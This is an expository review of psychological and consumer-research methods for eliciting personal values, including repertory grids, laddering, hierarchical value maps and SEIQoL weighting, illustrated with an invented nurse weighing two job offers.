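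Some people find it awkward to compare three elements. They can see at once how two acquaintances differ but can't name a similarity first. Pairs are easier and are still used. *Overvaluation of weight and shape in obesity*, a clinical study from 2024, used them to elicit between 10 and 37 constructs per person. But according to Yorke, pairs tend to produce logical opposites, such as "supervised" and "unsupervised", instead of the contrast the person has in mind. When 24 people completed one grid with pairs and one with triads, the triads elicited a greater variety of constructs. It seems sensible to start with triads and switch to pairs if the person struggles.

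According to the George Kelly Society's guide, new information starts to level off at about 15 to 20 constructs and a similar number of elements. Yorke distrusts statistical stopping rules, because a construct can matter a great deal to someone without changing the pattern of ratings. He checked when the most important construct had appeared in 27 of his science teachers' grids, judging importance by which preferred ends the teachers would be least willing to give up. It came in the first third of the interview 8 times, in the middle third 12 times and in the last third 16 times (ties bring the total above 27). Across all the constructs, order and importance were almost unrelated. So important answers don't reliably come first, and Mara's three constructs are too few for real use.

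### Her constructs or the interviewer's

An interviewer can also supply the constructs and ask only for ratings. This is quicker and, like a fixed taxonomy, makes it possible to compare people. Researchers have long argued about whether it loses anything, and much of the early evidence concerns how extreme the ratings are. Yorke describes a 1962 experiment by Cromwell and Caldwell in which 44 students rated acquaintances more extremely on their own constructs than on other students'. Cromwell and Caldwell concluded that people use their own constructs more decisively. In 1970 Warr and Coffman found no difference when they chose the supplied constructs carefully. Extreme ratings are also doubtful evidence that a construct is meaningful to the rater, since, as Yorke noticed, bored people use the ends of a scale to finish sooner.

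A more relevant test is whether elicited constructs help someone else understand the person. *Differentiation and Sociality in Terms of Elicited and Provided Constructs* reports a study in which 30 undergraduates who had never met talked briefly in pairs and then guessed how their partners had rated themselves. They guessed significantly more accurately on constructs elicited from the partner than on supplied ones. This is encouraging because an assistant is in a similar position after a short interview, although predicting how Mara describes herself is easier to score than predicting which job would suit her.

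Supplied constructs work well enough for some purposes. In *Construction by interpersonal context and relationship to psychological outcomes*, Churchyard, Pine and colleagues had 33 people rate the same elements on supplied constructs and on their own. People who saw their various social selves as more different from one another were more anxious, whichever constructs they used. This difference was also related to the complexity of their thinking, but only when they used their own constructs.

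As with questionnaire items, people can read the same supplied construct differently. Yorke asked 29 college lecturers how likely various traits were to go together. For most, "conscientious" had no clear connection with being intelligent or creative, but for five it suggested someone dull and unimaginative. The averages hid this difference, and he found it only by reading each person's answers separately. Eliciting a construct doesn't remove the problem, but the interviewer has a chance to notice it during the conversation. A mixture of supplied and elicited constructs may be best for an assistant, as long as Mara produces her own before seeing any others. The education researcher Olson used that order with science teachers so that his five constructs would not influence their five.

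Yorke's deepest criticism, which applies to both kinds, is that a construct's meaning can change from one element to the next, even for the same person. "Trusted to decide" might concern patients' treatment in the clinic and exam questions in teaching, yet the arithmetic treats a 5 as the same in both columns. He concluded that short labels can't convey what people mean and that researchers should collect fuller accounts. Winter considers relying too heavily on the grid as limiting as abandoning its numbers. An assistant can compromise fairly easily by storing what Mara said about each construct next to the ratings.

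### A grid in clinical use

Wozniak and colleagues used the method with women staying in two English mother-and-baby units, which give inpatient care to mothers in a mental health crisis together with their babies. They chose ten elements, including the woman's actual self, her ideal self, her actual and ideal selves as a mother, a friend with children and another mother on the unit. Twelve women supplied constructs by comparing random sets of three elements, marked which end of each construct they preferred, and rated every element on each construct using a ten-point scale. Eight of them rated the same elements on the same constructs again around the time they left.

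The study standardised distances so that 1 is roughly the typical distance between two elements in the same grid. On that scale, the ward is 1.3 from Mara's ideal job and the clinic is 0.3. Among the eight women with both grids, the average distance between actual and ideal self fell from 1.45 to 0.96, and seven of the eight moved closer to their ideal. Their view of themselves as mothers improved less consistently, with five moving closer to the ideal and three moving away. One woman's distance from her ideal fell from 1.28 to 0.60 for her general self but rose from 1.36 to 1.70 for her self as a mother.

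A single self-esteem score would have hidden that woman's split. The study can't show that the units caused the improvement, because it had no comparison group and the women might have recovered anyway. Its researchers consider the grid less open to interviewer bias than an ordinary interview, but the study did not test this.

### When a construct is a value

Most constructs are not values. The George Kelly Society's examples include "young–old", which a person might use constantly without caring which end anyone is at. Mara could also have sorted her jobs by whether they were in town. Even a construct with a preferred end isn't necessarily a value. She may prefer jobs with free parking, though parking doesn't matter to her in its own right.

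Wozniak and colleagues sorted their 129 constructs with a standard coding scheme, and only one, "creative–clinical", fell under values and interests. This undercounts values because the scheme sorts constructs by topic. For example, "caring–cruel" went under the moral heading, though caring could be a value for the woman who said it. Still, most of the constructs described feelings, personal characteristics or ways of relating to people. An assistant that copied the preferred end of every construct into a value profile would fill it with terms like "calm" and "sociable", many of which would not be values.

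One way around this is to use values as the grid's elements. Dvoinin and colleagues gave 65 people, some of them with schizophrenia, sixteen statements such as "Be healthy" and "Create new things, live creatively", and had them rate each statement mainly on their own constructs. Each column of the grid then represents a possible value, and correlations between columns suggest how the values are related. But the researchers wrote the sixteen statements, so the list, like a fixed taxonomy, may omit some of a person's values.

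Before treating Mara's constructs as her values, someone has to check each one against other situations and ask her why it matters. "Trusted to decide" holds up in other situations if she also resents her sister checking on her, or left a choir because the conductor controlled everything. "My hours are mine" is harder to judge, because she would give the same row of ratings whether she prizes her independence or needs free afternoons while her mother is ill.

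## Asking why until a value appears

Mara's grid could not show why the invented nurse wants her hours to be her own. An interviewer can find out by asking her why, then asking why each answer matters, until she has nothing new to add. Psychologists and market researchers call this laddering. The chain of answers, from a concrete preference up to a value, is a ladder.

### Mara's ladder

The interviewer starts with something Mara already prefers, "my hours are mine", and asks why that is important to her. She says she can be free on Tuesday afternoons and doesn't have to ask anyone's permission. When an answer contains more than one reason, as this one does, the interviewer asks why about each reason separately.

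Mara's mother has chemotherapy on Tuesday, and if Mara couldn't take her, she would go through it with strangers. When the interviewer asks why that matters, Mara says "you don't leave people halfway". Asked why again, she can only say that you just don't. On the other branch, not having to ask permission matters to Mara because it means people trust her to decide, which is already one of her constructs. The interviewer stops both branches there, because Mara has run out of answers on the first and repeated herself on the second. Dvoinin and colleagues used the same two stopping rules, and also stopped when a person didn't want to go on.

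Her answers form one ladder with two branches:

- my hours are mine → free on Tuesday afternoons → I can take my mother to her treatment → she doesn't go through it with strangers → you don't leave people halfway
- my hours are mine → I don't have to ask permission → I'm trusted to decide

Part of Mara's preference therefore depends on her present circumstances. The ward's hours would be much less of a disadvantage if it could keep her Tuesdays free, and she will no longer have this reason for wanting control when the treatment ends. "You don't leave people halfway" will probably last longer. It may also explain why she wants to see how her patients turn out, since it sounds more like staying with people until they are well than checking her own judgement.

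However, an assistant shouldn't assume so. Korenini, in *Conducting Consistent Laddering Interviews Using CLAD*, warns that people can use similar words for different constructs, and that an interviewer who merges them can no longer tell what each one leads to. It is safer to build a separate ladder from "see how people turn out" and ask Mara whether the two ladders meet.

### From a doctoral thesis to snack chips

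Laddering comes from Dennis Hinkle, a doctoral student of George Kelly's. *Hinkle's theory of construct implications*, an entry in The Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology, recounts the story that Hinkle told Kelly that Kelly had never made clear what a construct was, and Kelly suggested that Hinkle sort it out. Hinkle's 1965 thesis proposed that a construct's meaning lies in what it implies and what implies it. According to the encyclopaedia's entry *Laddering*, he expected people's more abstract constructs to be harder to change, and he devised the questioning procedure to reach them. Bannister and Mair named the procedure laddering in 1968.

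In Hinkle's version, the interviewer asks for the opposite of each new answer, then asks which of the two the person prefers. Korenini gives an example about choosing a job, in which the answers go from a wide area of expertise (versus a narrow one) to not being expendable (versus being expendable) and then to financial stability (versus insecurity). As in a grid, the opposite can change what a preference means. When Stojnov and colleagues laddered "war versus peace" with Serbs in the 1990s, one of the contrasts they reached was "surviving versus being slaughtered".

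The psychologist Robert Neimeyer developed a variant he called dialectical laddering for people who can't say which end they prefer because both have drawbacks. It might suit Mara if she were torn between training junior nurses and working alone.

Jonathan Gutman and Thomas Reynolds brought laddering into consumer research around 1980. Gutman's means-end theory holds that people choose a product for its attributes, want the attributes for their consequences, and want the consequences because they serve personal values. *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation* (Reynolds and Gutman, 1988) gives an example from a study of salty snacks. One woman's ladder ran from flavoured chips to a strong taste, eating less, not getting fat, a better figure and finally self-esteem. An advertiser could use this to appeal to self-esteem instead of flavour. According to The Internet Encyclopaedia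 of Personal Construct Psychology, the marketing literature often cites Kelly but never Hinkle.

The new purpose also changed the method. Marketing interviewers have to classify each answer as an attribute, a consequence or a value, and they keep trying to move up towards values. They also need results they can combine across many people. An assistant working for one person doesn't need the three levels or the combined results, but it can use much of the interviewing technique.

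### When the person gets stuck

People often reply that they just like something. Reynolds and Gutman suggest that the interviewer then ask about a particular occasion, what would happen without the thing, or how the person's habits have changed, though sometimes staying silent is enough.

An interviewer can also ask why someone doesn't do the opposite. In one interview, a person who bought wine coolers (a light alcoholic drink) in 12-ounce bottles could give no reason except habit. When the interviewer asked why not 16 ounces, the respondent said that a bottle that size would get warm and go to waste, and mentioned being in charge of the family budget. The ladder ended at responsibility to the family.

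Their other suggestions are riskier for a personal assistant. One is to ask why other people do the same thing. A respondent who drank coolers at parties "just because they have them" explained that the hosts wanted to impress people, probably for their self-esteem. Reynolds and Gutman's summary of this ladder has self-esteem at the top, although the respondent was talking about the hosts' motives. An assistant that did this would put the values of Mara's colleagues in her profile. Another suggestion is for the interviewer to reveal something personal, typically made up, to make the respondent feel less inhibited. Reynolds and Gutman call this the most dangerous option, and an assistant that depends on Mara's trust shouldn't use it.

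Even with these probes, Reynolds and Gutman typically obtained no more than one ladder from about a quarter of respondents, and two or three from the rest.

A vague answer can also block a ladder. Korenini interviewed a teacher of Slovene about four textbooks, and all four of her initial constructs led to "an efficient way of learning the language". She couldn't say why efficiency mattered, because it seemed self-evident. An ordinary laddering interview would have ended there, with five constructs. Korenini instead asked her to be more specific, and she replaced "efficient" with four narrower answers, such as a simple way of learning new words. From these she could continue to students' independence and social life.

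Korenini also laddered down, which means asking in what way something is true instead of why it matters. This uncovered relevant features of the textbooks that the initial comparisons had missed, and the final network had 17 constructs. His software suggested where to look by checking whether the teacher's ratings of the textbooks on the lower constructs predicted her ratings on the higher ones. This is a single case, reported by the software's inventor, and a good interviewer might have noticed the vague answer without the software. But an assistant can easily copy the remedy. If Mara says the clinic would be "better for my life", the assistant should ask in what way before it asks why.

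### Free talk, single chains and tick-boxes

In soft laddering, the person talks freely while the interviewer follows branches in the answers and returns to earlier points. Someone then has to work out which answers belong to which ladder. Hard laddering, often done on paper, makes the person complete one ladder at a time, with each answer more abstract than the last. One common form asks for three attributes, up to three consequences of each, and up to three reasons why each consequence matters, or 39 answers if the person fills in every space.

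Hard laddering suits large surveys because it needs no interviewer and leaves little doubt about which answer leads to which. However, without an interviewer, nobody notices that "efficient" is too vague. The form also makes Mara give her answers in a fixed order, whether or not her reasons have one. Kilwinger and van Dam (2021), in *Methodological considerations on the means‐end chain analysis revisited*, note that soft laddering is usually recommended for exploratory studies with fewer than 50 people. It should also suit an assistant with one user, since the assistant can keep the whole conversation and check with Mara that it has understood her.

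The association pattern technique, which ter Hofstede and colleagues introduced in 1998, is even closer to an ordinary survey. In a table with attributes along one side and consequences along the other, respondents tick the pairs they think are linked. They do the same for consequences and values. This makes large samples practical, but researchers have to supply the entries, usually from earlier interviews, so the technique can miss a person's own values just as a fixed taxonomy can. The format also determines the direction of the links. Van Rekom and Wierenga (2002) point out in *Means-End Relations* that because the rows and columns contain different things, respondents can't report that two entries lead to each other.

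### Turning many ladders into one map

Advertisers want a picture of a whole market, so consumer researchers combine everybody's ladders. They first code the answers, grouping similar ones under one label. Reynolds and Gutman illustrate this with 67 hypothetical ladders about wine coolers, coding both "not too drunk" and "not too tired" as "avoid negatives of alcohol".

The researchers then fill in an implication matrix, a table with a row and a column for every label. Each cell counts how often the row's label led to the column's. In the wine-cooler example, carbonation led directly to "refreshing" 10 times. It led to "thirst-quenching" four times directly and six times with other answers in between.

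Researchers draw a hierarchical value map from the matrix, with attributes at the bottom and values at the top. To keep the map readable, they leave out links mentioned fewer times than a cut-off, usually three to five in a sample of 50 or 60 people. If some respondents link A to B and others link B to C, the map will show A leading to C through B, even if no one gave that whole chain.

Kilwinger and van Dam tested how much these choices matter. Their team interviewed 31 Ugandan banana farmers about where to get planting material. The interviewers elicited constructs by having the farmers compare suppliers three at a time, then used soft laddering. Each farmer produced 16 ladders on average. The coded ladders contained 88 constructs and 420 different direct links, and 60% of those links were each mentioned by only one farmer.

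The counting rule made a large difference. A researcher can count every mention of a link or count only the farmers who mentioned it. Under the first rule, one talkative farmer may add several mentions of the same link. Kilwinger and van Dam chose cut-offs that kept about the same share of links under both rules.

| | Counting every mention (cut-off 6) | Counting farmers (cut-off 4) |
|---|---|---|
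| Links on the map | 53 | 51 |
| Attributes shown, out of 40 | 10 | 15 |
| Values shown, out of 25 | 15 | 6 |

So more than half the values appear on one map and only a quarter on the other, although both come from the same interviews. According to Kilwinger and van Dam, most published studies don't report which rule they used.

The map also changed when Kilwinger and van Dam merged "improved cultivar" and "traditional cultivar" into "cultivar type". The new map showed that farmers linked the type of banana plant to disease resistance and adaptability, but it no longer showed that they liked traditional plants for their taste and long life and improved ones for their big bunches. Kilwinger and van Dam call this kind of merging "condensing" to distinguish it from coding, which only groups different wordings of the same idea.

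They also argue that a construct can be important to someone who never mentions it. Suppose one group of farmers says that using less pesticide saves money and protects health, while another mentions only money. The second group may care less about health, may not know that pesticides can harm it, or may be organic farmers, who never think about pesticides. This example is hypothetical, not a result from the interviews, but the point is sound. Mara's ladder doesn't mention pay. She may not care about it, may not know that the two jobs pay differently, or may take an adequate salary for granted. An assistant that left pay out of its advice because she hadn't mentioned it would be guessing which of these explanations is true.

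An assistant serving only Mara can omit most of this analysis. It doesn't need a group value map, and it shouldn't apply a cut-off, because something she mentions only once may be decisive. A list of links can replace the implication matrix unless she has produced dozens of ladders. The only coding left is deciding whether two of her answers mean the same thing, and the assistant can ask her that.

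### Whether the links run only upwards

Laddering assumes that people's reasons form a hierarchy, in which concrete things serve more abstract ones and not the reverse. Van Rekom and Wierenga suspected that the questioning creates much of this order. An interviewer who keeps asking why something is important pushes the person toward more abstract answers, and has no reason to ask whether the latest answer also leads back to the previous one.

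Earlier studies had found some backward links anyway. In one weight-loss study, almost as many answers went from self-esteem to physical appearance as from appearance to self-esteem. Kilwinger and van Dam later found something similar in Uganda, where some farmers wanted to earn money to expand the farm and others wanted to expand it to earn money.

Bell, Caputi and Miller (2016) explain in *Modeling hierarchical relationships in Hinkle's implications grid data* that Hinkle also required three implications for a hierarchy: A implies B, B implies C, and A implies C. Hinkle did not test whether people's constructs met this condition. Laddering doesn't test it either, because the interviewer asks only about neighbouring steps.

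Van Rekom and Wierenga tested the direction of the links in two studies. In the first, 20 Dutch students ranked ten possible employers and answered laddering questions about their preferences. The researchers then mailed 1,000 students a questionnaire about the 11 concepts that the first group most often gave as ends, such as "feel fine", "be motivated" and "get far in your career". The 136 students who completed the relevant part judged, for each of the 55 pairs of concepts, whether A was a means to B and, separately, whether B was a means to A.

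Many links ran both ways. For example, 93% of these students agreed that feeling fine was a means to performing properly, and 96% agreed with the reverse. Across the 55 pairs, the figures for the two directions had a positive correlation of 0.28, whereas a strict hierarchy should produce a negative one.

That result could conceal a disagreement, with half the students believing firmly that A leads to B and the other half that B leads to A. The researchers therefore analysed each student separately, using a statistic called ρ (rho):

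e^ρ = (odds that A leads to B, if the student says B leads to A) ÷ (odds that A leads to B, if the student says it doesn't)

The calculation allows for how readily the student names links in general, and how often each concept serves as a means or an end. A ρ of zero means that a link in one direction doesn't change the odds of a link in the other. Negative values suggest a hierarchy, and positive values suggest two-way links. The average ρ for the 126 students with usable answers was 1.20, which means that a link in one direction multiplied the odds of a link in the other by about 3.3 (e^1.20). But students varied widely. ρ was positive for 70 of them, negative for 45, and exactly zero for 11.

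To check whether this was due to chance, the researchers compared each student's number of two-way links with the numbers in 10,000 random tables in which every concept served as a means and as an end equally often. One student, for example, had 10 two-way links, against 8.84 expected by chance. Few students differed clearly from chance on their own, but the combined result for the 121 who could be tested did (z = 3.22, p = 0.001). Another 15 couldn't be tested because they had ticked so many boxes, marking an average of 47 of the 55 pairs as running both ways.

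The second study took place at a Dutch software company. The researchers interviewed 25 employees about what motivated them at work and drew 24 concepts from the interviews. To keep the questionnaire short, they divided the concepts among three versions. Of the 248 employees who received one, 146 replied. All three versions gave the same result as the student survey, with a somewhat stronger average ρ.

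| | Students | Employees, version 1 | Employees, version 2 | Employees, version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 11 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Correlation between the two directions | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Average ρ | 1.20 | 1.56 | 1.88 | 2.30 |
| Combined z | 3.22 | 2.18 | 2.70 | 4.62 |

Proponents of laddering, including Reynolds, who helped create it, blame such findings on how researchers apply the method. In *A hard look at hard laddering*, Phillips and Reynolds (2009) compared soft and hard studies of the hierarchy and reclassified their content codes. They concluded that the conflicting results seem to come from violations of laddering's basic assumptions, but called for more research on how much those assumptions matter.

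Still, the Dutch results may not apply broadly. Both questionnaires used only concepts that had often come up as ends or had appeared in the upper half of a value map. The interviews about employers had also produced concrete attributes, such as "large company", but the questionnaire left them out. Links between a concrete attribute and a value probably run one way much more often than links between abstract concepts. Even among the abstract concepts, some links had a clear direction. For example, 90% of the students thought that learning something was a means to feeling fine, but only 42% thought the reverse.

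A person can believe that two things cause each other and still want only one of them for its own sake. A student may believe that motivation improves performance and that good performance is motivating, yet care about motivation only because it improves performance. To find out whether Mara values control of her hours for its own sake, an assistant could ask whether she would still want it if her mother were well and nobody made her ask permission. If she wouldn't, the reasons above it in the ladder explain the preference.

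The studies give good reason not to treat the top of a ladder as the most important part. The students also rated how important each concept was to them. These ratings correlated at 0.74 with the number of links a concept had in the questionnaire, but at −0.09 with its height on the map from the interviews. "Get far in your career" was near the top of the map but had the lowest average rating. These figures are rough because there were only 11 concepts, but the contrast is large.

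Van Rekom and Wierenga also suggest that once an interviewer has reached a person's most central concept, further questions may lead away from it. If the interviewer had pressed Mara after "you don't leave people halfway", she might have said "self-respect", which is more abstract but less useful for judging which job would suit her.

They still recommend laddering because it is good at finding links and getting people to state what seems obvious to them. Mara's profile should therefore keep every step of the ladder, not only the last. The assistant should also ask whether the reverse is true before recording that one abstract value serves another. For example, being trusted to decide might help Mara see patients through, but she might also earn that trust by seeing them through.

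### Pictures as a starting point

The metaphor elicitation technique relies on interpretation more than the other consumer methods do. Gerald Zaltman, a marketing professor at Harvard Business School, developed it in the 1990s because he believed that much of people's thinking is not verbal. Participants spend about a week collecting pictures that express how they feel about a topic. In a long individual interview, they explain each picture, compare some of them in threes, answer laddering questions and help make a collage. Researchers then look for metaphors that recur across participants, such as a journey or a balance.

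Mara might bring a photograph of a half-built bridge and explain that it stands for patients who go home before they are well. The picture would then have helped her express something she might not have said otherwise. A researcher could also decide that it shows a fear of leaving the ward, but that interpretation might be perceptive or wrong. An assistant could use pictures to start the conversation, but it should record Mara's explanation of them and ask her about any interpretation of its own.

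## Letting a person name and weight what matters

Mara's ladder showed why she wants her hours to be her own, but not how much that matters to her compared with, say, helping new nurses. Medicine has a method for finding such weights. Psychologists at the Royal College of Surgeons in Ireland developed the Schedule for the Evaluation of Individual Quality of Life (SEIQoL), an interview in which people name the areas of life that matter most to them and weight each one. They objected that standard questionnaires impose outside values on patients. McGee, O'Boyle and colleagues (1991) point out in *Assessing the quality of life of the individual* that a broad question about physical mobility is a poor substitute for asking about churchgoing or duck-shooting.

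### Five areas, five ratings and a disc

*Schedule for the Evaluation of Individual Quality of Life (SEIQoL)*, a manual by O'Boyle, Browne and colleagues (1995), describes the shorter version of the interview. The interviewer asks the person for "the five most important areas of your life at present", without giving examples. The answers should be areas rather than people, such as "marriage" rather than "wife". The interviewer records the person's own label and what they mean by it, because "golf" might stand for leisure, company or being fit enough to play.

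Mara, the invented nurse, names caring for her mother, her patients' outcomes, her own time, and training new nurses, then can't think of another. As a last resort, the interviewer can read out a list of nine common answers, such as family, health and work, leaving out any she has already given. She picks finances, and the interviewer marks that answer as prompted.

Next, Mara draws a bar for each area to show how it is going now, from 0 (worst possible) to 100 (best possible). Finally, she adjusts a disc with five coloured parts, one for each area, until the size of each part matches the area's relative importance. The parts always add up to 100. O'Boyle and colleagues warn that people often confuse these two tasks, for example by giving a large part of the disc to whatever is going well.

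Mara's weights are 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10, and her ratings are 70, 40, 30, 60 and 80. The SEIQoL index multiplies each rating by its weight, expressed as a fraction, and adds up the results:

0.30 × 70 + 0.25 × 40 + 0.20 × 30 + 0.15 × 60 + 0.10 × 80 = 21 + 10 + 6 + 9 + 8 = 54

### Why the areas and weights matter more than the index

An assistant can do very little with an index of 54, because someone who rated all five areas 54 would get the same index, whatever the areas were. Two of McGee and colleagues' participants had indexes of 77.1 and 77.7, but one gave independence 43% of the weight, while the other didn't name it and included love life and aesthetics.

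The index is also an imperfect summary of how people feel about their lives. Dürner, Reinecker and Csef (2013), in *Individual quality of life in patients with multiple myeloma*, interviewed 64 people with this blood cancer and also asked them to rate their overall quality of life directly. The index and the overall rating correlated at only 0.52. One man rated his life at 60, although his index was 89.3. Most of the patients were in hospital, which may have lowered their overall ratings without affecting the five areas they had named.

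The areas and weights are much more useful because an assistant can apply them to options the person hasn't tried. The interview wasn't meant for this, but the arithmetic is the same. Suppose Mara guesses how she would rate each area in either job.

| Area | Weight | Now | Ward post | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring for my mother | 30 | 70 | 70 | 80 |
| How my patients turn out | 25 | 40 | 40 | 90 |
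| My own time | 20 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Bringing on new nurses | 15 | 60 | 90 | 20 |
| Finances | 10 | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| Index | | 54 | 59.5 | 69.5 |

The clinic is ahead by 10 points. Her mother has the largest weight but adds only 3 points, because the two jobs hardly differ in that respect. Her patients add 12.5. The new nurses subtract 10.5, so they affect this decision far more than you would expect from their weight.

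Swing weighting takes such differences into account from the start. As *A new method for valuing health* explains, the person imagines each criterion improving from its worst level to its best, gives 100 to the improvement they want most, and gives the others smaller numbers. Mara could do this for the actual range between her two offers. Those weights would suit this decision better than the disc, but she would need new ones for the next decision. The disc gives a general picture that an assistant can keep.

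### Stated weights and weights worked out from judgements

In the original SEIQoL, people never stated their weights. McGee and colleagues tested it on 42 healthy people at a travel vaccination clinic. After naming and rating their five areas, participants looked at 30 bar charts, each representing a hypothetical life. The bars were labeled with the person's own areas, and a computer had chosen their heights at random. One chart might show Mara a life in which her mother is well looked after and she has plenty of free time, but she never hears about a patient again and is short of money. She would then mark how good that life would be overall.

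A statistical method called multiple regression finds the weights that best predict the person's marks from the heights of the bars. If raising the bar for patients by 10 points typically raised Mara's mark by 2.5 points, and the same rise in finances raised it by 1, her patients would get two and a half times the weight of her finances. In the study, the fitted weights explained 75% of the variation in people's marks on average. Ten of the charts were repeats, and people's marks for the two copies correlated at 0.74. The weights differed widely between people. Among the 35 who named health, its weight ranged from 3 to 59 out of 100.

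This procedure, called judgement analysis, spares people from having to put a number on importance, which they may never have thought about. But it is impractical in many clinics and for people with cognitive impairment, so the same group developed the disc. *Development of a direct weighting procedure for quality of life domains* (Browne, O'Boyle and colleagues, 1997) compared the two methods in 40 healthy people, who used both on two occasions. The two sets of weights differed by an average of 7.8 points the first time and 7.2 the second, a large difference given an average weight of 20. Browne and colleagues concluded that the methods are not interchangeable. The disc weights were more stable, and 55% of the participants could later identify their own disc weights.

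None of this shows which method better predicts what people would choose. The disc seems the better default for an assistant, because Mara can see her weights and correct them immediately. But the assistant should check how much its advice depends on the exact weights. In Mara's case, the ward would score higher than the clinic if the weight for new nurses rose from 15 to about 26 and the other weights shrank in proportion. That change is only a little larger than the typical gap between the two methods, so it would be sensible to tell Mara this and ask whether 26 sounds wrong to her.

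### Strivings, projects and exercises from therapy

"My own time" names an area of life, but not what Mara is trying to do with it. In the 1980s, the psychologist Robert Emmons asked people to complete the sentence "I typically try to…" about 15 times. Mara might write "keep in touch with nurses I trained" or "avoid asking for favours". People then rate each of these personal strivings for qualities such as importance and effort. They can also judge whether success in one striving helps or harms each of the others, which shows an assistant the links between them that the disc leaves out. This is a lot of work, since 15 strivings require 210 such judgements.

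Brian Little, a psychologist influenced by Kelly, asked instead about personal projects, such as Mara's certificate in wound care. People list what they are working on, choose about ten, and rate each for importance, enjoyment, difficulty, progress and so on. Projects are concrete and easy to list, but most are goals rather than values, so an assistant would have to ask why each one matters.

Acceptance and commitment therapy helps people act on their values even when doing so brings up painful feelings. Its Valued Living Questionnaire lists ten areas of life, including parenting, work and citizenship. The person rates how important each area is, then how consistent their actions over the past week have been with their values in it. The second rating is useful to an assistant that also learns from behaviour. A high importance rating with a low consistency rating would show that Mara's avoidance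 of news about former patients wasn't due to indifference.

In the Bull's-Eye exercise, the person writes down a value in each of four areas (work or education, leisure, relationships, and personal growth or health) and marks on a dartboard how closely they are living by it. They also describe what gets in the way.

Counsellors who practise motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change, often use a card sort. A common set has 83 cards, each with a value and a short definition. The person sorts the cards into piles by importance and ranks the top few. The counsellor then asks what those values mean to the person and how their present behaviour fits with them.

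| Method | What the person supplies | What is fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| SEIQoL with disc | Areas, ratings and weights | The number of areas and the focus on the present |
| Personal strivings | The strivings and ratings of them | The opening words and the rating scales |
| Personal projects | The projects and ratings of them | The rating scales |
| Valued Living Questionnaire | Ratings only | The ten areas |
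| Bull's-Eye | Values in their own words, distances from the centre, and obstacles | The four areas |
| Values card sort | The order of the cards, and extra values on blank cards | The values and definitions on the printed cards |

The therapy exercises are meant to start a conversation and encourage change, so a therapist may be satisfied with an answer that does that, but an assistant also needs the answer to be accurate. The most useful parts to borrow are probably the Bull's-Eye's blank space for a value in the person's own words and the questionnaire's rating of consistency.

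### What people name when nobody gives them a list

McGee and colleagues' participants named religion, education, politics and the environment, which standard questionnaires on quality of life seldom cover. Only two of the 42 gave virtually the same five areas. The participants also repeated the procedure with five areas typical of those questionnaires, such as physical functioning and living conditions. The two resulting quality-of-life scores correlated at 0.49, so they shared less than a quarter of their variance.

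A larger study by Hamidou, Baumstarck and colleagues (2017), *Domains of quality of life freely expressed by cancer patients*, interviewed 205 French cancer patients who were about to have chemotherapy, and each patient's caregiver. Family was the most common answer, given by 90% of patients and 88% of caregivers. But 44 patients named their environment and 33 named their love life. Neither has its own scale in the standard cancer questionnaire the patients also completed, which covers symptoms, overall health and how well people function.

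Hamidou and colleagues also found that the patients' SEIQoL index was only weakly related to their scores on that questionnaire, with no correlation stronger than 0.27. This is less convincing evidence that the questionnaire omits something, because a noisy index would also produce weak correlations. In addition, they describe the first rating as one of importance when explaining the procedure, but treat it as a rating of how well each area is going when reporting the results. If some patients rated importance, there would be little reason to expect the index to match a health questionnaire.

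Dürner and colleagues offer better evidence that unusual answers matter. Their 64 patients named 320 areas, of which 29, including "my pet" and "sleep", fitted none of the main categories. These 29 areas had an average weight of 22.6, compared with 13.5 for work and 13.2 for finances. A fixed list of common areas would have missed them, even though the people who named them considered them more important than an average area.

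### Naming what is on one's mind

A serious weakness of free naming is that people may name whatever is salient or going badly instead of what they value. Mara gave her mother the largest part of the disc while her mother was having chemotherapy. The SEIQoL script makes such answers more likely because it includes a suggestion to think about areas that would cause most concern if they were missing or going badly. That suggestion is reasonable when a doctor wants to know how a patient is doing now, but it is a problem for a value profile that should still be accurate after the treatment ends.

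The wording of a question can change what an answer refers to, even when the label stays the same. In *Comparison of two instruments for measurement of quality of life* (Wettergren, Hedlund Lindberg and colleagues, 2014), 40 patients with gastrointestinal cancer named the five most important areas of their lives, then the five most important areas that cancer had affected, for better or worse. The labels were similar both times, but patients explaining "leisure" talked about choir singing, gardening and boating after the general question, and about trips they couldn't take and golf they couldn't play after the question about cancer. Everyone answered the general question first, so the order may have contributed. Even after the general question, patients who named finances mostly meant money trouble caused by long sick leave.

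People don't always name the areas of life that are going badly. McGee and colleagues also interviewed 40 outpatients with irritable bowel syndrome or peptic ulcers, and 70% of them named health, compared with 83% of the healthy group. The difference was not statistically significant, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if people simply named what was going badly. McGee and colleagues suggest that patients may have found the need for health self-evident, or wanted it mainly for work and leisure.

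That explanation suggests that people leave out things they take for granted, which is also a problem with laddering. In *Individual (ized?) Quality of life measurement in palliative treatment*, Westerman, Hak and colleagues recorded interviews with 31 lung cancer patients. Several noticed only after finishing that they had forgotten something important, such as health. The answers were also a mixture of threats, traits, roles and values, including "pain", "being positive" and "being a grandmother". People may also leave out topics that seem less respectable, which Hamidou and colleagues suggest is one reason so few patients named their love life. Those who did gave it 32 points on average, nearly as many as the 35 that health received from the patients who named it.

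The clearest evidence that people forget what matters to them comes from *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008). The study asked business students to list every objective that mattered in choosing a business school, a choice they had all made already. The students then ticked the relevant items on a list of 28 and matched them with the objectives they had written. On average, the 62 who completed the task correctly had written down 6.0 of the objectives they ticked and missed another 7.6. Some of the missed objectives may have mattered little, since ticking a box is easy. But the students also ranked their objectives, and 71% had missed at least one of their top five, while 10% had missed the most important one.

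For *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (2010), Bond and colleagues later asked students why they had missed objectives in choosing a poster. About half of those who gave a usable answer said that their thinking had been too narrow, and about a third said they hadn't thought hard enough. In the experiments that followed, people listed more objectives, with no loss of quality, when they were given the names of categories to think about, or when they were challenged to add more and warned that important objectives were missing. Giving examples, or issuing the challenge without the warning, helped less.

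An assistant can use both remedies once Mara has finished her own list. It could tell her that most people leave out several things that matter to them, then ask about skills, later prospects and daily life in each job. It could also use the regions of Schwartz's circle as categories. Any categories bring back some of the influence of a fixed list, so the assistant should mark which answers came after a prompt, as the SEIQoL interviewer does. It should also drop SEIQoL's requirement of exactly five areas, which Westerman and colleagues call arbitrary.

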